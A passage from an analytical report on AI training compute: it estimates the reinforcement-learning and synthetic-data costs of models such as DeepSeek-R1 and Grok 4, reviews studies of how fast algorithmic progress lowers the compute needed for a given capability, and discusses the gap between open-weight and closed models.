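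Epoch AI also points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend more on experiments than on final runs, so copying hasn't removed the need for experiments. If copying lets followers skip some experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute than of OpenAI's. Denain and Wu found this at MiniMax but not at Zhipu AI, and they draw no firm conclusion because the comparison covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

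The share may be the wrong measure, though. Outside final training runs, OpenAI spent 24 times as much as Zhipu AI and 41 times as much as MiniMax. Yet Zhipu AI produced GLM-5, one of the leading open-weight models of early 2026. It's hard to see how it managed this on that budget without learning a good deal from others, although some of that learning may have come from training on rivals' outputs rather than from copying their methods. So spillovers probably save followers a large part of the cost of experiments, even if they don't save enough to close the gap.

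### What a budget can't show

A budget shows what resources a company has, but not what any one model cost. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool, according to Tom's Hardware, and hasn't said how it divides that pool between building models and serving customers. Even with full records, the cost of a model would depend partly on accounting conventions, because one experiment can improve several later models and a failed run may teach researchers what to avoid in all of them. MiniMax's R&D spending also covers video models, which have little to do with the gap in language models.

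A company can use the same budget to train both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI's R&D spending, for example, paid for both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5. The comparison between Anthropic and the two Chinese companies therefore applies to developers with small budgets, but not to every open-weight model.

A company's total compute is not enough to infer the size of its largest training run. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed data-centre power that the company has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in under nine days.

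## Compute spent after pre-training and on synthetic data

Until recently, 6ND left out very little of a model's training compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek spent 119,000 GPU-hours on training the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on post-training. Counting only the pre-training tokens would leave out about 4% of the total GPU-hours. Epoch AI finds that until about September 2024, most language models took 100 times as much compute to pre-train as to post-train.

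Since then, developers have used far more reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and some have had their own models write part of the training data. A count of pre-training tokens leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating that data.

### What reinforcement learning costs per token

In reinforcement learning, a model has to write the text it learns from. DeepSeek's version works in rounds. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and software scores them, for instance by comparing them with a known solution or running the model's code against tests. A training step then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. For a model with N active parameters, each token costs roughly:

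- 2N FLOP to generate, because generation is a forward pass
- 2N for a forward pass through a reference model, an earlier copy that keeps the new version from drifting too far
- 6N to train on, as in pre-training

The total is 10N per token, compared with 6N in pre-training, so

C_RL ≈ 10 × N × T

where T is the number of tokens the model generates. If a second model grades the answers, it adds another 2 FLOP per token for each of its own active parameters. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, do without the reference model, which brings the cost down to 8N. They also drop any question whose answers all get the same score, since no answer is then better than average. The tokens in those answers cost 2N each and teach the model nothing.

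Long answers require extra compute for attention, which the formula leaves out. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that for DeepSeek-V3's design, attention doubles the compute needed to generate a token once answers average about 4,000 tokens.

Chips also do much less arithmetic per hour when generating answers than in pre-training, because they have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token of an answer. In pre-training, one read covers thousands of tokens. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers per round on 512 GPUs, or 16 per GPU, so each read covered few tokens. Answers also differ in length, so chips that finish early may have to wait. At 50 tokens per second, the speed Epoch AI gives for DeepSeek's own service, one answer at the initial limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes.

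### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek built R1 in two main steps, both starting from V3's pre-trained base model. It first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. It then used some of R1-Zero's cleaned-up answers to start the training of R1, which went through more fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the GPU-hours for each step:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Relative to V3's pre-training |
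|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | 100% |
| V3 long-text training | 119,000 | 4.5% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |

The last three rows add up to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared this with much higher figures for American models, but the $294,000 excludes the base model. Adding V3's pre-training and long-text training brings the total to about $5.9 million. Neither figure includes trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, for which DeepSeek gives no hours. One could argue for a figure below $294,000, since R1-Zero is a separate model and R1's own training took only 41,000 hours.

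Epoch AI estimated the cost in January 2025, before DeepSeek published these figures. It assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 65,536 answers of about 4,000 tokens, and got 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero. If the chips were as busy as in pre-training, that would cost about $1 million. Epoch AI guessed the same amount for all of R1's training after V3, because it didn't know the number of answers per step or the cost of the second round of reinforcement learning.

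The dollar estimate was 3.4 times too high, which isn't bad for a guess made from so little information. The FLOP estimate was much further off. DeepSeek used 512 answers per step, not 65,536, and ran 10,400 steps, which makes 5.3 million answers in all. If they averaged 4,000 tokens,

10 × (37 × 10⁹) × (5.3 × 10⁶ × 4,000) ≈ 8 × 10²¹ FLOP

Answers got longer late in training, after DeepSeek doubled the length limit. An average answer length of 10,000 tokens would give 2 × 10²² FLOP, still only a thirtieth of Epoch AI's estimate. That estimate is too high for the published hours, in which the chips could have done only 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP even at their full 16-bit speed.

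Epoch AI's cost estimate came out much closer because a second error partly cancelled the first. It had called a utilisation of around 5% unrealistic for reinforcement learning. The published hours imply about 2% to 6%, compared with 35% in V3's pre-training. (These percentages depend on the assumed answer lengths, and attention would raise them somewhat.)

Reinforcement learning therefore took 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's pre-training but probably less than 1% as many operations. V3's total of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is thus a close enough estimate for R1 as well. Epoch AI's figure of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 probably includes its old estimate for the reinforcement learning. The difference between the two figures corresponds to only about a month of lag.

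### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4

By December 2025, DeepSeek was spending considerably more on reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) puts the budget at more than 10% of the pre-training cost, but doesn't specify whether "cost" means GPU-hours or FLOP. GPU-hours seem the more natural reading. Assuming the baseline is V3's pre-training, the budget was at least 266,000 hours if cost means GPU-hours, nearly twice the total for R1. If it means FLOP, the budget was at least 3.3 × 10²³, roughly 17 to 40 times the estimate for R1-Zero.

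DeepSeek also doesn't say whether the budget includes all the intermediate models it trained. It used reinforcement learning to train a specialist model for each of six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and then used these models to generate training data for the final model. Before that, it trained the base model on another 944 billion tokens to adapt it to a new attention mechanism. With 37 billion active parameters, this extra training took 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 6% of the compute used to pre-train V3.

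xAI has made much bigger claims for Grok 4, but they're hard to turn into FLOP. xAI says that it ran the model's reinforcement learning on Colossus, its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding* describes this training as being "at pretraining scale" and adds that xAI had made its training six times as compute-efficient. According to Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, the company said it had used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as for Grok 3. Without a figure for Grok 3, the multiple says little about the total.

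At the launch, Elon Musk went further, saying that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", according to R&D World. Epoch AI estimates 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok-2, so this would mean 3 × 10²⁷ for Grok 4, six times Epoch AI's estimate for that model. xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times more reinforcement-learning compute than any rival model, but he probably had no way to check his rivals' figures. Neither claim is a good basis for an estimate.

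Suppose instead that Grok 4 had the same pre-training as Grok-3, that pre-training accounts for all of Epoch AI's 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP figure for Grok-3, and that reinforcement learning used as many GPU-hours as pre-training. Grok 4's total compute then depends on how busy the chips were during reinforcement learning. The last two columns compare Grok 4 with Llama 3.1 405B, assuming frontier compute grows fivefold a year.

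| Utilisation in reinforcement learning | Grok 4 total (FLOP) | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as in pre-training | 7.0 × 10²⁶ | 18x | 22 months |
| a quarter as high | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 12x | 18 months |
| a tenth as high | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 10x | 17 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁶ falls within this range. So even if xAI spent as much chip time on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the uncertainty about utilisation changes the gap by only about five months.

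### What more reinforcement learning buys

Adding reinforcement-learning FLOP to pre-training FLOP makes sense only if the two have roughly similar effects. The best public evidence on how performance grows with reinforcement learning comes from Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on NVIDIA GB200s, mainly to train a dense model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems from training and, every 100 steps, measured how often the model solved them.

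For each training method, they fitted a curve of the form

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the share of answers that are correct and R₀ is that share at the start. A is the ceiling the model approaches, C_mid is the compute that achieves half of the possible gain, and B is the steepness. The curve predicted performance well. After fitting it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, they could forecast the result at 100,000 hours closely.

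B was about 2 for the paper's best method. At that value, a model has made half of its possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 98% at eight times. A developer who keeps running the same training on the same model therefore eventually gains very little from the extra compute.

The ceiling also depends on the method. In one test, calculating the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same method differed by only about 0.02. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. So two developers could spend the same compute on reinforcement learning and end up with quite different models.

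The base model matters even more. Khatri and colleagues applied the same method to Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, and it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. This suggests that pre-training and reinforcement learning are partly complementary, so total compute alone can't show whether a developer divided it sensibly between them.

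These results come mostly from one kind of problem and from models that are small by frontier standards. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which is the easiest setting in which to predict performance. The study leaves to future work a way to convert between pre-training and reinforcement learning compute, so it's safer to report the two separately.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

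Earlier GPT models each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the trend, about 15 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for all of GPT-5's training.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller run because post-training had become a much better investment. When post-training takes 1% of the compute, a developer can triple it and add only 2% to the total. Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pre-train could match one that cost $200 million, with $2 million spent on post-training for each. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold saving is a rough number from limited data and varies by benchmark.

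Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the same techniques to GPT-4.5 because it faced market pressure to release soon and a model of that size was too slow and expensive to experiment on. Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI lacked either the compute and time for those experiments or enough good post-training data. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this mattered. All of this is inference from outside the company, but it fits what OpenAI released.

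GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4.5 but ranks below it by training compute, and more careful accounting probably wouldn't change that order. For GPT-5 to have used as much compute as GPT-4.5, Epoch AI's estimate would have to be missing 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly five times the amount it includes. Compute misranks the two models because OpenAI got more capability from each operation when training GPT-5, and it could misrank any models from before and after late 2024 for the same reason.

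This advantage should shrink as post-training grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months, and tripling it from there would double total training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected that such growth couldn't last much more than a year.

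### Synthetic data from a developer's own models

Writing a token of synthetic data costs about 2 FLOP for each active parameter of the model that writes it. Developers usually throw some of the text away, which raises the price of what they keep. If they keep a share f of the tokens,

cost per kept token = 2 × N_writer / f

Training on that token once takes 6N FLOP. When the model that generates the text is the same size as the model being trained, generating adds a third to the training compute if the developer keeps all the text. If the developer keeps one token in ten, the total is about 4.3 times the compute of training alone. Training on the same text several times spreads the compute used to generate it over more passes.

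R1's fine-tuning data makes a good example, because DeepSeek published most of the numbers. The dataset has 805,000 samples, and about 627,000 of them are worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, science and logic. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 write several answers to each problem and kept only the correct and readable ones. The kept solutions contain 4.1 billion tokens:

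2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4.1 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP

*DeepSeek-R1* doesn't state how many answers DeepSeek discarded. If it kept a quarter of the tokens, generation used 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. Fine-tuning on the full dataset two or three times used another 1.9 to 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The total is about 0.1% of V3's pre-training compute. The 5,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek lists for creating the data support this estimate. At 5% utilisation, they would yield about 12 billion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek kept.

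Even very wasteful filtering can be cheap at this scale. For V3.2, DeepSeek had a model attempt each of its synthetic agent tasks up to 100 times and dropped any task it never solved. The 4,417 tasks that survived account for about 440,000 attempts. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, they cost 3.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of a percent of V3's pre-training. (The tasks that DeepSeek dropped would add to this, but *DeepSeek-V3.2* doesn't give their number.)

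Synthetic text for pre-training takes much more compute to generate because there is so much more of it. One common approach is to have a model rewrite web pages into cleaner or more instructive text. Reading the original page and writing the new version each take 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so if the two are the same length, the total is 4 FLOP per parameter per token written.

Imagine that a developer trains a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on as many tokens as V3, and that 5 trillion of them are rewritten text. It discards half of the rewrites, so the writer has to produce 10 trillion tokens. A writer with 37 billion active parameters would use

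4 × (37 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 45% of the compute for the training run itself, or about three months of lag. If the model generating the synthetic data were a tenth of that size, it would add only 4.5%. If it were ten times the original size, it would use 4.5 times as much compute as the training run, and leaving that out would shift the lag by more than a year.

The most important thing to know when estimating synthetic-data compute is the size of the model that generates the data, which developers rarely disclose. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training didn't involve any larger or more expensive model. That rules out synthetic data from a larger model in this one case, but Anthropic could still have used a model of similar size.

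It's also unclear which model's total should include the compute used to generate shared data. DeepSeek used R1's fine-tuning data to train six smaller models too. Counting that compute in full for every model would count it several times, while counting it only for R1 would understate the compute behind the smaller models. DeepSeek-V3 raises a similar problem because part of its post-training used reasoning generated by an R1-series model. V3's 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training almost certainly don't include the compute used to train that model.

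### Which way the gap moves

The omissions matter most for estimates based on counts of pre-training tokens, and most of those are for open-weight models. A closed model's estimate may already include some post-training if it is based on the number of chips and the length of a run, since that total covers everything the chips did in that time. Estimates imputed from benchmark scores already reflect any gain from post-training, so adding post-training compute to them would count its benefits twice.

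For the open-weight models with good data, the correction is small. R1's reinforcement learning adds less than 1% to its FLOP. V3.2's reinforcement learning might add 10% and its extra pre-training another 6%, which together would shift the lag by about one month. If an estimate for a closed model leaves out reinforcement learning that used as much compute as pre-training, the estimate is half the true figure, and the true lag is about five months longer than estimated.

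So reinforcement learning is more likely to make the published gap too small than too large. DeepSeek's view supports this. The company names too little post-training compute as one of three reasons why open models trail closed ones on hard tasks, though it was introducing a model with more post-training compute when it said so. Closed developers have increased their post-training compute quickly. Khatri and colleagues cite OpenAI as reporting that o3 used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as o1.

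The effect of synthetic data is harder to judge. Closed developers have larger models to write with and more chips to run them on, so they may well have more uncounted compute here too. But an open-weight developer that relies heavily on a large unreleased model of its own could have an even bigger omission relative to its small final run. (Text from another developer's model raises separate questions about the teacher's compute.)

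Determining how much compute goes to post-training and synthetic data would require separate figures for each stage of training, including model size, tokens generated, tokens trained on and GPU-hours. DeepSeek came close to providing these for R1, and its figures were enough to show that the FLOP estimate was at least 30 times too high. Closed developers could disclose much less and still show how much the published estimates leave out. They could give the share of a final run's FLOP spent on reinforcement learning, the amount of synthetic text, and the size of the model that generated it relative to the model being trained, none of which would reveal how large the trained model is.

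## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, uses the MMLU scores of OpenAI's other non-reasoning models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match that score. By this estimate, the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year, or roughly 30 to 3,000 over five years.

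The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better training data also contributes, and they state it as a factor per year. At 3x a year, a developer a year from now can match today's model with a third of the compute. Published estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x a year, and they differ in large part because they measure different things.

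### Early estimates

In 2020, Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the performance level chosen. Early methods could have reached an easy level just by using more compute, so better methods seem to matter little. At a hard level, early methods might have needed an absurd amount of compute, so better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress.

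For language models, the standard figure has been 3x a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It starts from the Chinchilla scaling law,

loss = E + A / N^p + B / D^q

where E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model (N) and the dataset (D) grow. Ho's team assumed that better methods make a model and its dataset behave as if they were larger, by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. They fitted those growth rates to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and found a total saving of about 22,000x.

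A later recalculation with more data gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 64x a year. The study also wrongly assumes that all developers are equally good at any one date. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho, who also wrote the newsletter essay, calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

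### The capability index and the slope k

A year later Ho tried again with benchmark scores. The difficulty is that benchmarks saturate within a year or two, so old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this with the statistical model that also produces the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each AI model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

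score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the same kind of S-shaped curve that benchmark imputation uses, here running from 0 to 1. (C and D stand for capability and difficulty here, not for compute and tokens.) A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit more capable scores 73%, and one half a unit less capable scores 27%. GPT-5 and a model from 2023 don't need a test in common, as long as models in between link their tests together.

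Ho and colleagues fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using release dates or training compute. The units are arbitrary, and the published index rescales them. On the paper's own scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year.

They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b goes up by Δb, a developer can reach the same capability with exp(Δb / k) times less compute.

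To measure k, one needs models that differ in compute but share the same methods and data. Ho and colleagues had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. With that k, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, and

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

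The estimate is therefore 6x a year. It changes a great deal with the choice of family:

| Family used for k | k | Rise in b per year | Fall in compute per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x | 2x–10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x | 1x–10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x | 7x–50x |

A small change in k has such a large effect because k enters the calculation twice. Part of the 0.55 units a year comes from larger training runs, and that part is k × ln(g), where g is the yearly growth in frontier compute. Better methods get credit for the rest. Dividing by k then converts this remainder into compute:

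fall in compute per year = exp(0.55 / k) / g

With g at about 4.5, this gives 22x for k = 0.12, 5.9x for k = 0.168 and 3.5x for k = 0.20, close to the published results. With a lower k, methods account for more of the improvement, and each unit of improvement is equivalent to more compute.

Ho and colleagues are least confident in the LLaMA 3.1 result because they can't explain why its k is so low, but they had no strong reason to exclude it. Other ways of fitting the data are inconclusive. Fitting one line to every model with a compute estimate gives a k of 0.22 and a fall of only 2.7x a year. That k is probably too high, because later models had both more compute and better methods, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gives 20x a year, but the two rose together, so their effects are hard to separate.

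The rate may also have changed. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. With k at 0.168 and g at 4.5, the formula gives a rate of 1.8x a year before the break and 13x after it. This is only a rough indication because compute may not have grown at the same rate in both periods, the three Llama families predate reasoning models, and the method used to find the break also detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

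### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablation experiments to look for the inventions that saved compute, which a fit to past models can't identify. In each experiment, they replaced one component of a model with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

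| Newer component | Older component | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| normalisation before each block | normalisation after it | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67x |
| rotary position encoding | sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17x |
| cosine learning-rate schedule | earlier schedules | under 1.05x |

The compute savings from separate improvements also don't multiply when combined. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer with an older activation function, normalisation method, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Based on the individual results, it should have needed 3.55 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. An LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, needed 7.9 times as much at this scale, compared with a predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for mixture-of-experts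 designs, better data and better tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens), the total is under 100x, far short of 22,000x.

Their explanation is that some inventions save more compute in larger runs. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the avoidable part of the loss fell as compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs and −0.093 for Transformers. These exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows as its compute to the power 0.39 (0.093 / 0.067 − 1), so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9x to 29x as the target loss was lowered. The retro Transformer's exponent was −0.089, nearly the same as the modern one's, so the small improvements in the table seem to save about the same share of compute at any scale.

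The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most extra compute into a larger model, while the Chinchilla study advised growing the model and the dataset equally. Following the older advice wastes more compute in larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute level they use for 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers reduces the compute needed for a given capability by 352x, Chinchilla's split of compute between model size and training data by 3.7x, and everything else by 2.6x. Together, these changes reduce it by 3,360x, or 2.1x a year since 2012. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same inventions reduce it by only about 20x.

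The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The extrapolation extends five orders of magnitude beyond that. Varying the gap between the two exponents by 25% gives totals from 485x to 35,860x. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as carefully as Transformers.

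They ran no experiments on data, which may matter more than any of the components they tested. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo-2, a fully open model, reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3.7. Replacing OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, with the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb reduced it by a factor of 12.

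Doing both reduced the compute needed by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years, hardly more than the data alone. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, but they tested this by adding up effects on scores. Measured in compute, the gains seem to overlap a lot.

Patel and Han's rate is low partly because they used no reinforcement learning or synthetic data, and because some changes to model design do little in a small model but keep a very large run from failing. On the other hand, careful filtering may help small models more than large ones, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text. Patel and Han also tested only published recipes and datasets, so their figure doesn't include gains from closed developers' unpublished methods and data.

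### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

"Algorithmic progress" can refer to progress at the frontier or to catching up. Frontier progress is how much further a leading developer could get with the same compute by using better methods. Catch-up progress is how fast the minimum compute needed to reproduce a capability falls once somebody has reached it. The catch-up rate is usually more relevant to open-weight developers who trail the frontier, and it seems to be faster.

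*Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in December 2025, directly measures how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), it lists the models that reached the level with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line through their compute over time. The median fall across levels is 16x a year. A weighted average gives 57x, the source of the 60 in the title. The author expected a fall of 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

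The median is the better summary, because one level distorts the average. At 45 points, the line falls by 30,000x a year. Grok-3 was the first model there, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute. Nobody's methods improved tenfold in that week. (Removing Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B still leaves an average of 44x, so they aren't the whole explanation.)

The 20-point level may be the most informative. GPT-4 was probably the first model to pass it, and over the next 28 months seven later models each lowered the compute required. The fitted rate of decline is 8.6x a year, which means that by July 2025 a model could reach that level with about 1/150 of GPT-4's compute. The data for most of the higher levels cover less than nine months, which is too short to separate a trend from differences between individual models.

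A pair of Alibaba models shows a similar decline on a smaller scale. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took a tenth of the training compute, and beats the older model when used in its reasoning mode. This implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell at a rate of at least 40x a year. But the newer model also writes much longer answers, and the extra compute needed to run it offsets some of the saving in training.

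Followers improve faster for several reasons. They know that the capability is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. They can train on text generated by stronger models. The first model to reach a given level is also rarely efficient, because its developer wanted to get there first and may have used more compute than necessary.

An annual rate can be badly inflated if the first model to reach a capability used more compute than it needed. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed by 4x a year, and the first model used three times as much as necessary. After six months, better methods have halved the compute needed, and an efficient follower also avoids the threefold excess, so it needs only a sixth of what the first model used. That is equivalent to a 36x reduction per year. Over two years, the same assumptions give a 48x reduction, or about 7x per year.

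Some of the measured progress may not reflect real gains in capability. Developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and the index includes tests of tool use that nobody was training for in 2023. The method also uses the lowest compute estimate at each capability level, so mistakenly low estimates are likely to set the trend. In the comments on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic raised several of these objections but still predicted that the compute needed for one capability level would fall about 13-fold in a year, not far from the author's figure of 20.

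In the newsletter essay, Ho's best guess for overall progress, including post-training, is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He is uneasy that this implies DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, is about a million times more efficient, because the two designs don't look different enough for that. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the difference, but he isn't sure they explain all of it.

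Several other estimates are near 3x or 4x a year, including a 2025 guess of 4x by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and a figure of 3x from a study of open-model prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this agreement is little evidence for a slower rate, because Amodei's guess is about training models and the price study is about running them.

### What this does to a compute gap

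Let h be the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability. A model that took F₀ to train can then be matched t months later with

F = F₀ / h^(t/12)

For a closed model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, an open-weight developer would need the following amounts, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Yearly fall (h) | Where the rate comes from | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
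| 2.1x | Gundlach and colleagues | 69 | 48 | 23 |
| 3x | the 2024 study | 58 | 33 | 11 |
| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 41 | 17 | 2.8 |
| 10x | Ho's personal best guess | 32 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 16x | MIRI's median for catch-up | 25 | 6.3 | 0.4 |

The leading open-weight models of 2025 took 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If a closed model used 20 times as much compute as a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could match it with that smaller run after 33 months if the compute needed falls 3x a year, 20 months if it falls 6x, or 13 months if it falls 16x. Some of the saving comes from training later, so matching an older closed model with a twentieth of the compute does not by itself show that an open-weight developer is unusually good.

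Shared progress in training methods helps an open-weight developer match past closed models, but it doesn't bring it any closer to the best closed model of the same date. Suppose a closed developer trains with 10²⁶ FLOP per run, an open-weight developer trains with 10²⁵, and both benefit fully from progress of 6x a year. After about 15 months, methods are ten times as efficient, so the open-weight developer can match the closed model from the start of the period without buying more chips. But the closed developer's 10²⁶ FLOP now does what would have taken 10²⁷ before, so its compute advantage is still tenfold.

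In Ho and colleagues' equation, shared progress raises b for both developers, so a tenfold difference in compute still produces a capability gap of k × ln(10), or 0.39 units at k = 0.168. A new method that raised k to 0.20 would widen the gap to 0.46 units. Such scale-dependent gains could favour closed developers, and Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers with more compute have gained more from progress in algorithms.

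Their largest example, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, doesn't bear on the present gap, though, because practically every open-weight and closed developer now uses Transformers. A tenfold lead in compute counts as about 24-fold in effective compute when measured against an LSTM, because the larger run gains more from the Transformer, but it counts as only tenfold between two Transformers. Scale would widen the gap today only if more recent methods worked better in larger runs. Ho and colleagues wanted to test whether progress depends on scale in this way, but too few frontier models differ enough in training compute to show it.

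## Capability per unit of training compute, open-weight against closed

The 13x gap between the largest open-weight and closed training runs overstates open-weight developers' disadvantage if they get more capability from each FLOP than closed developers do, and understates it if they get less. Compute estimates imputed from benchmark scores can't show which is true, because they assume that a closed model is as efficient as the reference models. Other evidence comes from a regression that compares developers at equal compute and from pairs of models with similar scores.

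### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues, at MIT, collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from a leaderboard on which Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran the same tests on thousands of open-weight models. The study measures capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after adjusting for guessing, and it calculates training compute as 6ND. It then fits

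ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

where p is the adjusted score and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. Ten times the compute adds 0.789, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, the developer effect captures what one developer does better or worse than others, and the remainder is particular to each model.

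Dividing an effect by 0.789 turns it into powers of ten of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.789)

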